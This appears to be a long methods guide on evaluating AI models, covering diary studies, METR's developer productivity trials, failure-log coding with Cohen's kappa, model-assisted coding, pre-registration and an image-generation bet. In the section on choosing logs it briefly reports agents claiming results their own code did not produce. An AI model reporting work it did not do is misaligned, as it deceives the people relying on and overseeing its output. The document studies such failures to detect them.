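Pyo and colleagues' four-day study followed ten healthy people as they chose between models. All of them had a main model and turned to others for jobs such as checking facts or polishing text. Four had the same favourite for everything, three kept their main model for work, and three had different favourites for work and private life. A session with one model on one task would not show these patterns. Because participants gave different models different tasks, the satisfaction scores in such a diary can't rank the models. One participant sent casual questions about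 pharmacies to a fast version of Gemini and difficult work to GPT-5.2. If Gemini had scored higher, the easier questions might have been the reason.

Three participants traced a preference back to an early experience. One still trusted Claude for writing because it had once seemed calm compared with ChatGPT's "fancy words". That participant was recalling how the preference began, and the four-day study was too short to observe one forming. Pyo and colleagues acknowledge that it was also too short to see how people respond to the release of a major new model.

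The workers in Oh and colleagues' study often underestimated how long a task would take without a language model, though this evidence is self-reported because nobody timed the work. Some put tasks off until the study was over. Others accepted lower standards, including a graduate student who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Two people asked colleagues or friends for help and found it better than a model's. An hour without the model would probably have shown the slower work but not the postponed tasks. One student said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, which suggests that the four-day study understated how hard it is to go without a model.

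### Felt speed and measured time

Self-reports can be wrong even about whether a tool helps or hinders. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of AI tools with experienced programmers. The 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. Most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

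Developers forecast that AI would cut their time on tasks by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers used tools from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

The developers' forecasts of how long a task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could tell long tasks from short ones but still misjudged how much difference AI made. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so people have no direct comparison to remember.

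The "measured" times were also self-reports. Developers wrote down how long they spent on each task, and the researchers used screen recordings as a check. These task-by-task records were accurate enough to reveal a large error in the same developers' overall impression. This favours a diary over a survey at the end, as long as participants record specific details first and give their overall judgement later.

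METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025 and included ten of the original developers, pointed towards a speedup, but the results were less reliable because developers held back some tasks. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A participant in the first trial recalls doing the same in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, keeping back important or daunting tasks so as not to risk having to do them without AI. Timing tasks also became harder with agents, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

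METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both could be accurate, because AI lets people do tasks that were not worth the effort before, such as METR's example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that hardly matters to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. A diary can address part of this problem by asking, "Would I have done this task without the model?"

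Asking only about time would be a mistake too. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, found that results about time were almost all positive, but five of the eight results that assessed the tools themselves were negative, mostly because of wrong or invented output.

### Checking entries against logs

Software can record when a conversation started, how many messages it contained and what the tester did with the text, without relying on anyone's memory. Yang and colleagues used server logs to reconstruct how each piece of writing had changed, separately from the writers' accounts. But a log doesn't record whether the tester was watching the screen, so when testing an agent, the diary entry should give how many minutes the tester spent watching, and the log can supply the total time elapsed.

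Logs need checking as well. Becker and colleagues labelled what the developer was doing about every ten seconds in 128 screen recordings, totalling 143 hours. They could use only 74 of the recordings in the analysis, because in the rest the developer had broken the rules on AI use, the recording had failed, or its length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. A small team can't label video on that scale, but it can compare one entry in ten with its log.

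### Turning a diary into a small experiment

Even with better records, a comparison between models isn't fair if testers choose which model gets which task. Assigning models to tasks at random fixes this. Doctors sometimes test a treatment on one patient by switching between it and another treatment in random order, in what is called an N-of-1 trial. A single tester can do the same with two models.

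Comparing two models is also easier on the tester than comparing a model with no model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active time to speed up the same script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could withhold a favourite one, but the task no longer came from their own work.

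A tester keeping a diary can randomise by task or by day. Randomising by task, as in METR's trials, yields more comparisons and suits short, separate tasks. Randomising by day is better when one task runs into the next or when the model remembers earlier conversations.

Consider a four-week schedule by days. The tester decides in advance which kinds of task count and what to measure, for example the average minutes of repair per task. Coin tosses could put A first in all four weeks, so the tester shuffles four cards instead, two marked "A first" and two marked "B first", and turns one over each Monday. The tester uses the first model on Monday and Tuesday and the other on Wednesday and Thursday. Monday and Wednesday are for settling in, and their entries stay out of the main comparison. On Friday the tester picks either model and writes down why, which preserves some of the free choice of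 ordinary use. The results might look like this:

| Week | Order | Repair minutes per task, A | Repair minutes per task, B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A first | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | B first | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | B first | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| 4 | A first | 15 | 8 | 7 |

On average, A's output needed three more minutes of repair per task than B's. But the gap was six minutes in the weeks when A came first and zero when B did. Perhaps the tester works better later in the week, which saves three minutes for whichever model comes second. In that case the effect of order cancels out in the average, and A's output does need three more minutes of repair.

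Carry-over could produce the same table. Suppose the tester learns from A's mistakes to write more detailed prompts, which then save six minutes a task with B, but learns nothing from B that helps with A. The models would be equally good, and the average of three minutes would be wrong. The results fit both explanations, so it is better to prevent carry-over than to subtract it afterwards. The tester should start each task in a fresh conversation with memory switched off, and use the same model throughout the task. Prompting habits persist even after a settling-in day, so a week of practice with both models before the trial also helps.

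Randomising doesn't stop a tester from saving a hard job for the preferred model, just as Oh and colleagues' participants put tasks off until they could use AI again. The diary should therefore list every postponed task. The tester also knows which model is in use unless a colleague hides the names. Becker and colleagues' developers knew when AI was allowed, and several said that being in an experiment sometimes led them to overuse it. Results from one person's four-week diary also may not apply to other people, however many entries it contains.

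### Drop-out, missed entries and privacy

Cao and colleagues started with 42 patients. Seven withdrew or stopped replying, and the researchers excluded ten more because their entries were consistently too short or had little to do with their health. Short entries are hard to analyse, but some patients may have written little because they didn't find the chatbot useful. The remaining 25 were mostly young women who were comfortable with AI, so the study's description of chatbots as constant companions comes from people who were likely to enjoy using them. Researchers should report how many participants left and when, and ask each of them for a one-line reason.

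Missed entries are easier to detect if participants also record days when nothing happened. Cao and colleagues had patients write "No consultation today" on such days, and contacted anyone who had been silent for more than three days. If conversations are logged, researchers can count those without an entry and, with permission, read a few at random to see whether they went worse than those with entries. Late entries should show when they were actually written.

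Diaries collect more private material than an hour in a lab does. Yang and colleagues told writers to keep confidential text out of the tool because it stored everything unencrypted. This excluded confidential work from the sample, and a model may fail differently on a contract than on a blog post. Testers should be able to withhold the transcript and still submit the rest of the entry, even if it says only "legal document, unusable, 20 minutes of repair", so that researchers can still count the failure. Logs also contain other people's words, such as a colleague's email pasted in for a summary, and those people never agreed to take part. Testers need a chance to delete such passages before anyone else reads the log, and they should mark each deletion.

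## Coding a failure log

Think-aloud sessions and diaries produce logs and notes but no counts. Coding the failures, or sorting them into defined categories, lets a team count them. A complaint like "It keeps dropping things" becomes "24 of 160 summaries left out a detail the reader needed", which anyone with the logs and the definitions can check.

*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a version of this procedure for people who build AI products. A reviewer gathers session logs (“traces”) and writes free-form notes on what went wrong (“open coding”), then groups similar notes into categories (“axial coding”). The reviewer counts the failures in each category and keeps reading until new logs stop changing the list of categories.

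The terms come from grounded theory, an approach to qualitative research that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. They wanted researchers to build categories from their interviews and field notes instead of starting with a theory and looking for examples of it. Strauss and Juliet Corbin later described axial coding as working out how categories relate to one another: when something happens, how people respond and what follows. Husain and Shankar use the term more loosely, for sorting notes into groups, which is enough to count failures but not to explain them.

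### Choosing the logs

In an invented example, a housing charity has 2,000 logs of sessions in which staff used a model to shorten letters, draft replies and write up meetings. The sample should include apparent successes as well as sessions that staff complained about, because people often miss failures, as many of Shome and colleagues' participants did when Operator froze. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI agents on 100 research tasks, describes another kind of hidden failure, in which an agent reports a result that its own code did not produce. The finished report can look fine, and a reader has to compare it with the log to find the problem. Coders also need the apparent successes to calculate a failure rate.

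Every way of picking logs has a weakness. According to *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar's longer guide, picking logs with bad user feedback misses whatever users don't report, and letting a model flag likely failures favours the kinds it can already detect. A small random batch can miss rare cases. Husain and Shankar suggest having an AI agent choose a varied first sample and later search for more failures like those the reviewer has found, with some random logs in every batch.

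Hand-picking logs is a good way to find categories, but the resulting counts can't be read as failure rates. Suppose a charity has 2,000 logs, 200 of them from long sessions. Its team reads 50 long and 50 short sessions, and finds failures in 20 of the long ones and 5 of the short ones. That is 25% of the logs the team read, but the estimated rate across all 2,000 is only about 13%, because short sessions are nine times as common as long ones. It is simpler to keep a random sample for counting and a separate set of hand-picked logs for finding categories.

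The charity's team draws 250 logs at random. It will use 100 to build the categories and the other 150 to check them. Husain and Shankar also suggest starting with about 100 logs, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that nobody has measured whether that is the right number. The right number depends partly on how rare the failures are.

### Notes on the first failure

The reviewer reads each log from the request to the end and writes a plain note on the first thing that went wrong, because later failures often follow from earlier ones. If a model misreads a date and then drafts three reminders with the wrong date in them, recording all four errors separately would make reminders look like the main problem.

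In *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators used a slightly different rule for AI agents. They noted each failure, its step and the reason for it, then marked the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. Agents make and correct many small mistakes in a long run, so this rule probably suits them better. Both rules hide later failures, so if the charity fixes its most common early failure, another category may grow simply because more sessions get far enough to reach it.

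Reviewers should note what went wrong and leave the cause for later. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that even experts disagreed about which step had caused a failure. Husain and Shankar think reviewers write better notes and get through more logs if they don't stop to diagnose. They also want reviewers to record problems that aren't the model's fault. If a support bot says an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reviewer should note the missing link even if the bot had no way to fetch one.

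The charity's notes might look like this:

| Log | Open note | Category, added later |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Shortened letter no longer says when the tenant must reply | Left out important information |
| 31 | Minutes don't say who agreed to ring the council | Left out important information |
| 52 | Asked for 100 words, got 170 | Broke a length limit |
| 77 | Reply to a bereaved tenant opens with "Great news!" | Wrong tone |
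| 90 | Arrears given as £640, but the source says £460 | Wrong name, date or amount |

### From notes to a codebook

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests sorting the notes into roughly five to ten themes, and warns against choosing the themes before reading the notes. Its author had done that with their own agent runs, and the early list of categories left out the kinds of failure that turned out to dominate.

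The team then writes a codebook, which gives each category a definition, examples and rules for borderline cases. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source models, used definitions and boundary examples for 60 narrow categories. The researchers practised on 50 reports together and discussed their differences before pairs of annotators labelled 705 reports.

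Narrow categories preserve more detail from the notes, but coders agree on them less often. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the overlap between annotators' labels was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for narrow ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If coders can't apply the narrow categories consistently, a team can record them for its own use and publish only the broad counts.

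### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

To find out whether the codebook means the same thing to different people, two of them code a fresh batch without conferring. Someone should first remove the model's name from the logs, since coders have expectations too. Here is how the charity's coders judged the next 100 logs:

| | Coder B: failure | Coder B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: failure | 20 | 10 | 30 |
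| Coder A: fine | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agreed on 80 of the 100 logs, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But they would often agree by chance, because most logs are fine. Each coder marked 30% as failures. If both had assigned those marks at random, they would have agreed on a failure 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and on a pass 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so chance agreement is 0.58.

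Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far the coders got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a popular scale from the 1970s, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement, although the cut-offs are arbitrary.

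Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the coders had agreed on 5 failures and 75 passes, and each had marked 10 more failures alone, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would rise to 0.745 and kappa would fall to about 0.22. A report should therefore print the whole table, not just kappa. Readers can then also see that the coders agreed on half of the 40 logs in the original table that at least one of them marked as a failure. That proportion is the Jaccard similarity, which some researchers prefer because it ignores the easy agreement on logs where nothing went wrong.

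### What a low kappa may reveal

A kappa of 0.52 can result from careless coding or an unclear codebook, so the team needs to read the 20 disagreements to find the cause. Suppose both coders caught every wrong amount and every broken length limit, but eight of the ten logs that only Coder A marked had left out something minor, such as a polite closing line, and nine of the ten that only Coder B marked were a little stiff in tone. Carelessness would have scattered the disagreements across all the categories, but these cluster in two. The codebook didn't define "important" information or a "wrong" tone, so the coders interpreted those terms differently.

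Trained coders can disagree even more than this. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three coders with backgrounds in education apply 72 codes to teachers' messages to an AI assistant. After three rounds of practice and discussion, the average Jaccard similarity between coders was 0.52. The researchers attribute this to a difficult codebook, which often required coders to guess a teacher's unstated purpose.

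When coders disagree, each points to the words in the codebook that led to their decision, and the team rewrites those words. "Left out important information" might become "left out a detail that the reader needs in order to act, such as a deadline, an amount or a name; ignore greetings and repeated points". The coders then try the new version on logs they haven't discussed. The charity kept 50 logs in reserve for this. The team should report agreement from before each discussion, because discussion can produce agreement that the codebook alone would not.

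Coders can reach high agreement after several rounds of coding and discussion. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, the three experts who built the categories reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round. By then they had talked through many hard cases, and they may not have added everything they learned to the codebook. Giving the codebook to someone who had missed the discussions would be a harder test.

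### One expert or several

Husain and Shankar usually prefer to have one domain expert, a "benevolent dictator", make the decisions without a second coder. This is reasonable for a team improving its own product, because one person is quicker than a committee and often has the authority to set the standard. If the charity's head of casework says that every letter must include the reply date, the team can adopt that rule without calculating a kappa.

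Outsiders have less reason to accept a standard set by one person, particularly if that person already had a view of the model. Different people also notice different things. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received dietary or mathematics help to write criteria for judging a model's advice. One dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar. Lay users cared more about whether they could follow the answer, so an expert working alone might have passed a correct answer that they couldn't use.

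On matters of taste or offence, disagreement between coders can itself be a finding. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives the example of judging whether a comment is toxic. If researchers keep only the most common answer, a narrow split looks the same as near-unanimity. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in Google's research the usual three to five raters per item were often too few. Most small teams can't assign more than that to every log, but two people coding the same batch can show which categories need more opinions.

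### Criteria that change during grading

A single coder can also be inconsistent, because people change their minds about what to look for as they read outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. In their study, nine people who built products with language models tried EvalGen, a tool that helps users write automatic checks on a model's output. The participants worked with outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described them. They marked outputs good or bad and wrote criteria, thinking aloud for up to 40 minutes.

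Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of the two twice mentioned giving an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

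The study was small, and its volunteers had little time with a task most had not chosen. Their criteria might have settled after a few hours, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep coming. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 practitioners also discovered their criteria piecemeal while scoring things like essays and job applications. Shankar worked on both studies, so they aren't entirely independent.

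It is less clear whether drift makes the criteria better. Szymanski and colleagues asked participants to write criteria after reading only the prompt, then revise them after reading three answers. Some changes look like learning. When an answer recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, the dietitian added a rule against them. Others look more like overfitting, or adapting so closely to the examples at hand that the result doesn't carry over to new ones. Experts, lay users and language models all added criteria for features that happened to appear in the answers, such as a bulleted list of foods. Szymanski and colleagues leave the question open and did not test whether the earlier or later criteria gave more reliable scores.

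One recommendation is that experts write criteria before they see any output. Husain and Shankar recommend reading output first, because reviewers with a detailed checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. A team can combine the two approaches by writing down the few requirements that any output must meet before it starts reading, then taking open-ended notes and dating each criterion it adds.

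The team can check whether a new criterion is overfitted by applying it to logs that weren't used to create it, ideally from a different model. The criterion is probably worth keeping if the head of casework, who hasn't seen it, also thinks the logs that fail it are worse. If good letters fail because they lack bullet points, the team should drop the criterion.

### Recoding and counting

The coding rules change as the team works, so it judges early logs by a different standard from late ones. Once the codebook is stable, the team has to recode all the logs. The *AgentRx* annotators did this after freezing their definitions. Recoding matters even more before a confirmatory test.

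The charity's team can then report its results for all 250 logs:

| First failure in the log | Logs | Logs where it could have happened | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a detail the reader needs | 24 | 160 that shortened or summarised a text | 15% |
| Broke a length limit | 12 | 80 that set one | 15% |
| Wrong name, date or amount | 10 | 250 | 4% |
| Tone likely to offend the recipient | 6 | 120 letters and replies | 5% |
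| Any of these | 52 | 250 | 21% |

Omissions and broken length limits are equally likely when the task allows them. Without the third column, omissions would look twice as serious, because they are more numerous: staff ask for more summaries than fixed lengths. The rates for single categories are minimums because each log counts only once, under its first failure.

A table like this leaves out most of the detail that made the notes interesting. For example, "Tone likely to offend" covers both a slightly brisk reply and a reply of "Great news!" to someone in mourning. The team should keep each note and log number next to its code, and publish a typical example and the worst one for each category.

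### A published taxonomy

A set of failure categories meant for wider use is often called a taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a well-known one, MAST, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It covers systems in which several AI agents divide up a task, for example with one writing code and another checking it. Cemri and colleagues wanted to know why such systems often did little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks.

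Researchers developed a taxonomy of failures by applying grounded theory to 150 logs, with help from six expert annotators. They checked agreement in three rounds, and annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. For example, repeating finished steps counts as a design fault, and stopping before the job is done counts as a checking fault. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that a language model applying the taxonomy reached a kappa of 0.77 with the human annotators, and that the released dataset contains more than 1,600 labelled logs.

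The charity could not adopt MAST unchanged. The charity uses only one model, so it would have no failures to record in the group about agents working together, and no group clearly fits its complaints about tone. A published taxonomy is more useful after the team has drafted its own, because the team can then use it to check for anything they might have missed.

### Letting a model draft or apply the codes

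Language models can do much of this work. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) found across published studies that models were better at applying a codebook than at inventing one. In one study it cites, only 31% of the categories GPT-4 invented matched those of human coders, and 42% were not reasonable.

Systems newer than GPT-4 draft better codebooks. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) presents AutoTraceGT, which reads agents' logs and proposes categories. On three benchmarks, its categories covered at least 70%, and as many as 91%, of the kinds of failure that human experts had listed. It also proposed some that the experts' lists lacked. That would make it a valuable second reader, but a team that relied on it alone could miss some of the experts' categories, which may well be those that depend on knowing the users,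 like a tenant's bereavement.

A person should read the logs first. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) advises building the categories from human review instead of asking a model to invent them. Husain and Shankar want reviewers to annotate at least 30 logs before seeing any suggestions, because a model's guesses can bias their judgement. After that, an agent can search the remaining logs for similar failures while the reviewer accepts or rejects each one. A team would most want to see independent human coders test a codebook made with a model's help on new data, but *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) notes that few studies have done this.

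The evidence on applying a finished codebook is stronger. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people sorted the same research papers into 22 categories, and their kappa was 0.62. A model's kappa with the human coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), software labelled what AI agents were doing at each turn. Two researchers then labelled 200 random turns without seeing the software's labels, and their agreed labels matched the software's 94% of the time. Labelling an activity is easier than judging what went wrong, though. One of the researchers coded the main obstacle in the 67 failed runs by hand.

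Models have more trouble with fine distinctions. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that several models, given the same definitions, disagreed about the detailed causes of failures.

All these comparisons treat the human coders as the standard. To test this assumption, Liu and colleagues had five language models apply the same 72 codes as the three people. The average Jaccard similarity between models and people was only 0.30, against 0.52 among the people, which would normally count against the models. But an education researcher then compared pairs of codings without knowing who or what had produced them. When the researcher preferred one coding in a human-model pair, it was the human's 265 times and the model's 250 times.

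The average combines results that differed widely by model and by code. The researcher preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of decided cases and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. The human coders agreed with one another fairly well on when a teacher was planning an entire lesson, but in disputed cases the researcher endorsed their use of that code 32% of the time, compared with 56% for the models. The human coders seem to have shared a habit of applying the code too narrowly, which could not be detected from their agreement score. On a code for support pitched at different levels of ability, the researcher sided with the human coders 86% of the time and with the models 27%.

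One researcher made all these judgements, and another might have sided with the human coders more often. The counts for individual codes are also small. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat agreement among people or models as proof of accuracy. Asking several models to vote doesn't solve this, because models share tendencies too. When all five models assigned a code, the human coders had assigned it only 63% of the time.

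A team that checks a model's codes against hand-coded logs should do so one category at a time. People should code a random sample without seeing the model's codes, and the sample must include logs the model marked as fine, since any failures it missed will be among them. When the person and the model disagree, someone should look at the log before assuming the person was right.

### Logs that nobody collected

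Reliable coding doesn't correct a biased sample. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) examined more than 17,000 messages to 214 educational chatbots and found that the educators who tested the chatbots used them differently from end users. The coding was reliable, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.89 between human coders and the model. Coding only the educators' tests would have been just as reliable, but it would have misrepresented how end users use the chatbots.

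A team can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative sample if it knows how the logs entered it, as with the charity's long and short sessions. It can't correct for logs that don't exist, just as METR couldn't for the tasks that developers held back. Some of the charity's staff may have tried the model once, disliked it and gone back to writing their own letters. Even if two coders agreed on all 250 logs, the 15% omission rate would describe only the work that staff were willing to give the model.

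## Fixing prompts and scoring rules in advance

The charity's 15% omission rate describes a model that its staff have already used. Suppose the provider releases a new version, and someone at the charity says it drops fewer details. The old logs contain no output from the new version, and trying it on a few letters won't settle the question if the tester can decide afterwards which letters counted and what "dropping a detail" meant. Pre-registering the prompts, scoring rules, sample size and analysis, with a time stamp, fixes those choices before testing begins.

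### Drawing prompts from real use

Testers who invent prompts tend to choose tasks they expect a model to do badly. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) did this openly in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, writing 14 captions to probe suspected weaknesses in an early OpenAI image generator. This is a good way to find faults, but it can't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. Prompts for measuring that should come from real use.

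The charity starts by defining the population, meaning all the requests the result should apply to. It chooses every request staff sent between June and November 2026 to shorten or summarise a text. It leaves out the 250 logs it has already coded, because it developed its scoring rules from them. The remaining logs contain 1,100 such requests: 700 for letters, 300 for meeting notes and 100 for legal documents.

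A simple random draw of 120 would include only about 11 legal documents, too few to say much about them. So the team stratifies, or samples each group separately. It draws 60 requests at random from each group, then randomly splits each 60 into 10 for a pilot, 40 for the test and 10 for a reserve that nobody opens yet.

The results then need weighting, as they did for the charity's long and short sessions. Suppose the new version leaves out a needed detail in 2 of the 40 letters, 4 of the 40 sets of notes and 12 of the 40 legal documents. That is 18 out of 120, or 15%, the same as the old rate. But staff send seven letters for every legal document, so the weighted rate is about 9%. A team that hadn't committed to weighting in advance could see both rates and then choose whether to report an improvement or no change.

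A logged prompt such as "Make it shorter" is meaningless without the earlier messages, so the team has to replay the conversation or limit the population to opening requests. The team should replace tenants' names but keep typing errors, since real users make them. It can also ask staff for tasks that never reached the logs, but it should report those separately because nobody knows how common they would be.

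### What to freeze

The charity's plan might look like this:

| Decision | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new version leaves out a needed detail in fewer than 15% of requests |
| Wording | All 120 prompts in full, with any earlier messages, attachments and system prompt |
| Model | The provider's full version identifier |
| Settings | Every setting written out, defaults included; memory and web search off |
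| Attempts | One answer per prompt, each in a new conversation |
| Pass rule | The answer keeps every deadline, amount, name and decision that the reader needs in order to act |
| Raters | Two caseworkers, who score separately without knowing which model wrote the answers; the head of casework settles disagreements |
| Exclusions | A refusal counts as a failure; after a network error, the team resends the prompt once |
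| Sample size | 120 prompts, with no additions once answers arrive |
| Analysis | The omission rate, weighted by each group's share of real requests, with an interval around it |

The pass rule usually takes the most work. In *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, Willison (2026) tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 when OpenAI released it in April 2026, asking it for a crowded puzzle picture with a hidden raccoon. Willison gave the older model the same prompt and couldn't find a raccoon in its picture. Such a picture is hard to score because a missing raccoon is hard to tell from a well-hidden one. A pilot would expose this problem, and two raters can then refine the rule on the pilot answers, as they would a codebook, so that any criteria drift happens before the test.

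Testers also need a rule for handling refusals. DALL-E 2's content filter rejected a caption about a donkey playing tug-of-war with an octopus, apparently because it contained the word "war". Marcus and colleagues reworded the caption, which was reasonable for an exploration. In a confirmatory test, though, rewording would leave out a failure that users would have encountered and substitute an easier prompt.

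### A bet on five pictures

In one public bet about AI images, the bettors fixed some of these decisions in advance and left others open. In June 2022, DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things a user named but often combined them wrongly. If a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected slightly better models to solve this soon. A commenter called Vitor thought a real solution would be about as hard as general AI, and the two bet $100 on who was right.

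Alexander gives the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image model then available:

- in stained glass, a raven with a key in its mouth, on the shoulder of a woman in a library
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space with a lipstick-wearing fox in their arms
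- in pixel art, a farmer with a red basketball, inside a cathedral

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one or more of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had passed on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine of them accepted one of the cat pictures. Five accepted the best llama picture and five rejected it, partly because some thought the bell looked like a globe. None of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer or stood in a cathedral, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

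Surge AI had also asked raters to guess the prompt from the picture alone. In the published guesses, the llama's bell was around its neck or hanging from its snout, and no one mentioned lipstick or a cathedral. Alexander knew what each picture was supposed to contain and stood to win the bet, so it isn't surprising that he saw more of the requested details than the raters did.

The scores over three years were as follows:

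| Date of images | Model | Scorer | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1, with a second evenly split |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

The choice of scorer mattered a good deal. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Imagen 3 a pass on four prompts based on only four images each. Metaculus, a forecasting site, asked *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), with Surge AI's Edwin Chen as judge. The community forecast a 90% chance of yes, but the answer was no. Forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get.

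The terms also left Alexander to decide which model was best. In September 2022 he scored four models and announced the one that passed. Testing several models is fair in a bet about the best one, but each additional model adds another chance of a lucky win. The fixed number of images, however, worked as intended. Another Google model, Parti, passed two prompts but got a third right only on the eleventh image, which didn't count.

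Imagen refused to draw people, which nobody had planned for, so Alexander replaced the people with robots. Alexander then judged the farmer leniently because a robot farmer is an odd request. Some raters also pointed out that the wording "looking at a cat wearing a top hat" doesn't make clear who is wearing the hat.

Nobody had defined "red" beforehand. In 2022, most of Imagen's basketballs looked orange to the raters. In 2025, Gwern accepted GPT-4o's ball as red, allowing for the picture's overall yellow tint. The decision couldn't change the outcome, since GPT-4o had passed the other four prompts, but it might have in a closer contest. One workable rule would be to show three people the picture without the prompt and pass it if at least two call the ball red.

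Despite these gaps, the bet worked better than an ordinary argument about AI. Fixed terms and outside raters led Alexander to retract a claim he had published, and by 2025 even his critics accepted that he had won.

### One success in ten

Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the bet much easier to win than it looks. Suppose a model draws a prompt correctly in 20% of its images, and each image is independent of the others. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one correct image is 89%. If the same holds for all five prompts, the model has a 99% chance of meeting the bet's terms, even though 80% of its images are wrong. With one image per prompt, the chance would be about 6%.

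| Correct images | Chance of at least one in ten | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Images generated from the same prompt are probably not fully independent. Marcus and colleagues noticed that all ten images for a caption were in the same artistic style, even when the caption didn't mention one. If a model makes the same mistake on a prompt every time, generating nine more images won't help much.

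The right scoring rule depends on how people will use the model. In one test, DALL-E 2 produced ten images for each of 14 captions. At least one image was fully correct for five of the captions, but all ten were correct for none of them. An illustrator who can pick from ten drafts would care about the first result. Someone who wants to send out a model's letters unread should care about the second. That standard is hard to meet, because even a model that gets 80% of its answers right has only an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right.

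When testers save and score every attempt, readers can apply whichever scoring rule they prefer, and improvement is easier to see. GPT-4o's winning pictures all came on the first try, which is much stronger evidence than one success in ten tries, though either result would have won the bet.

### Five prompts and a general ability

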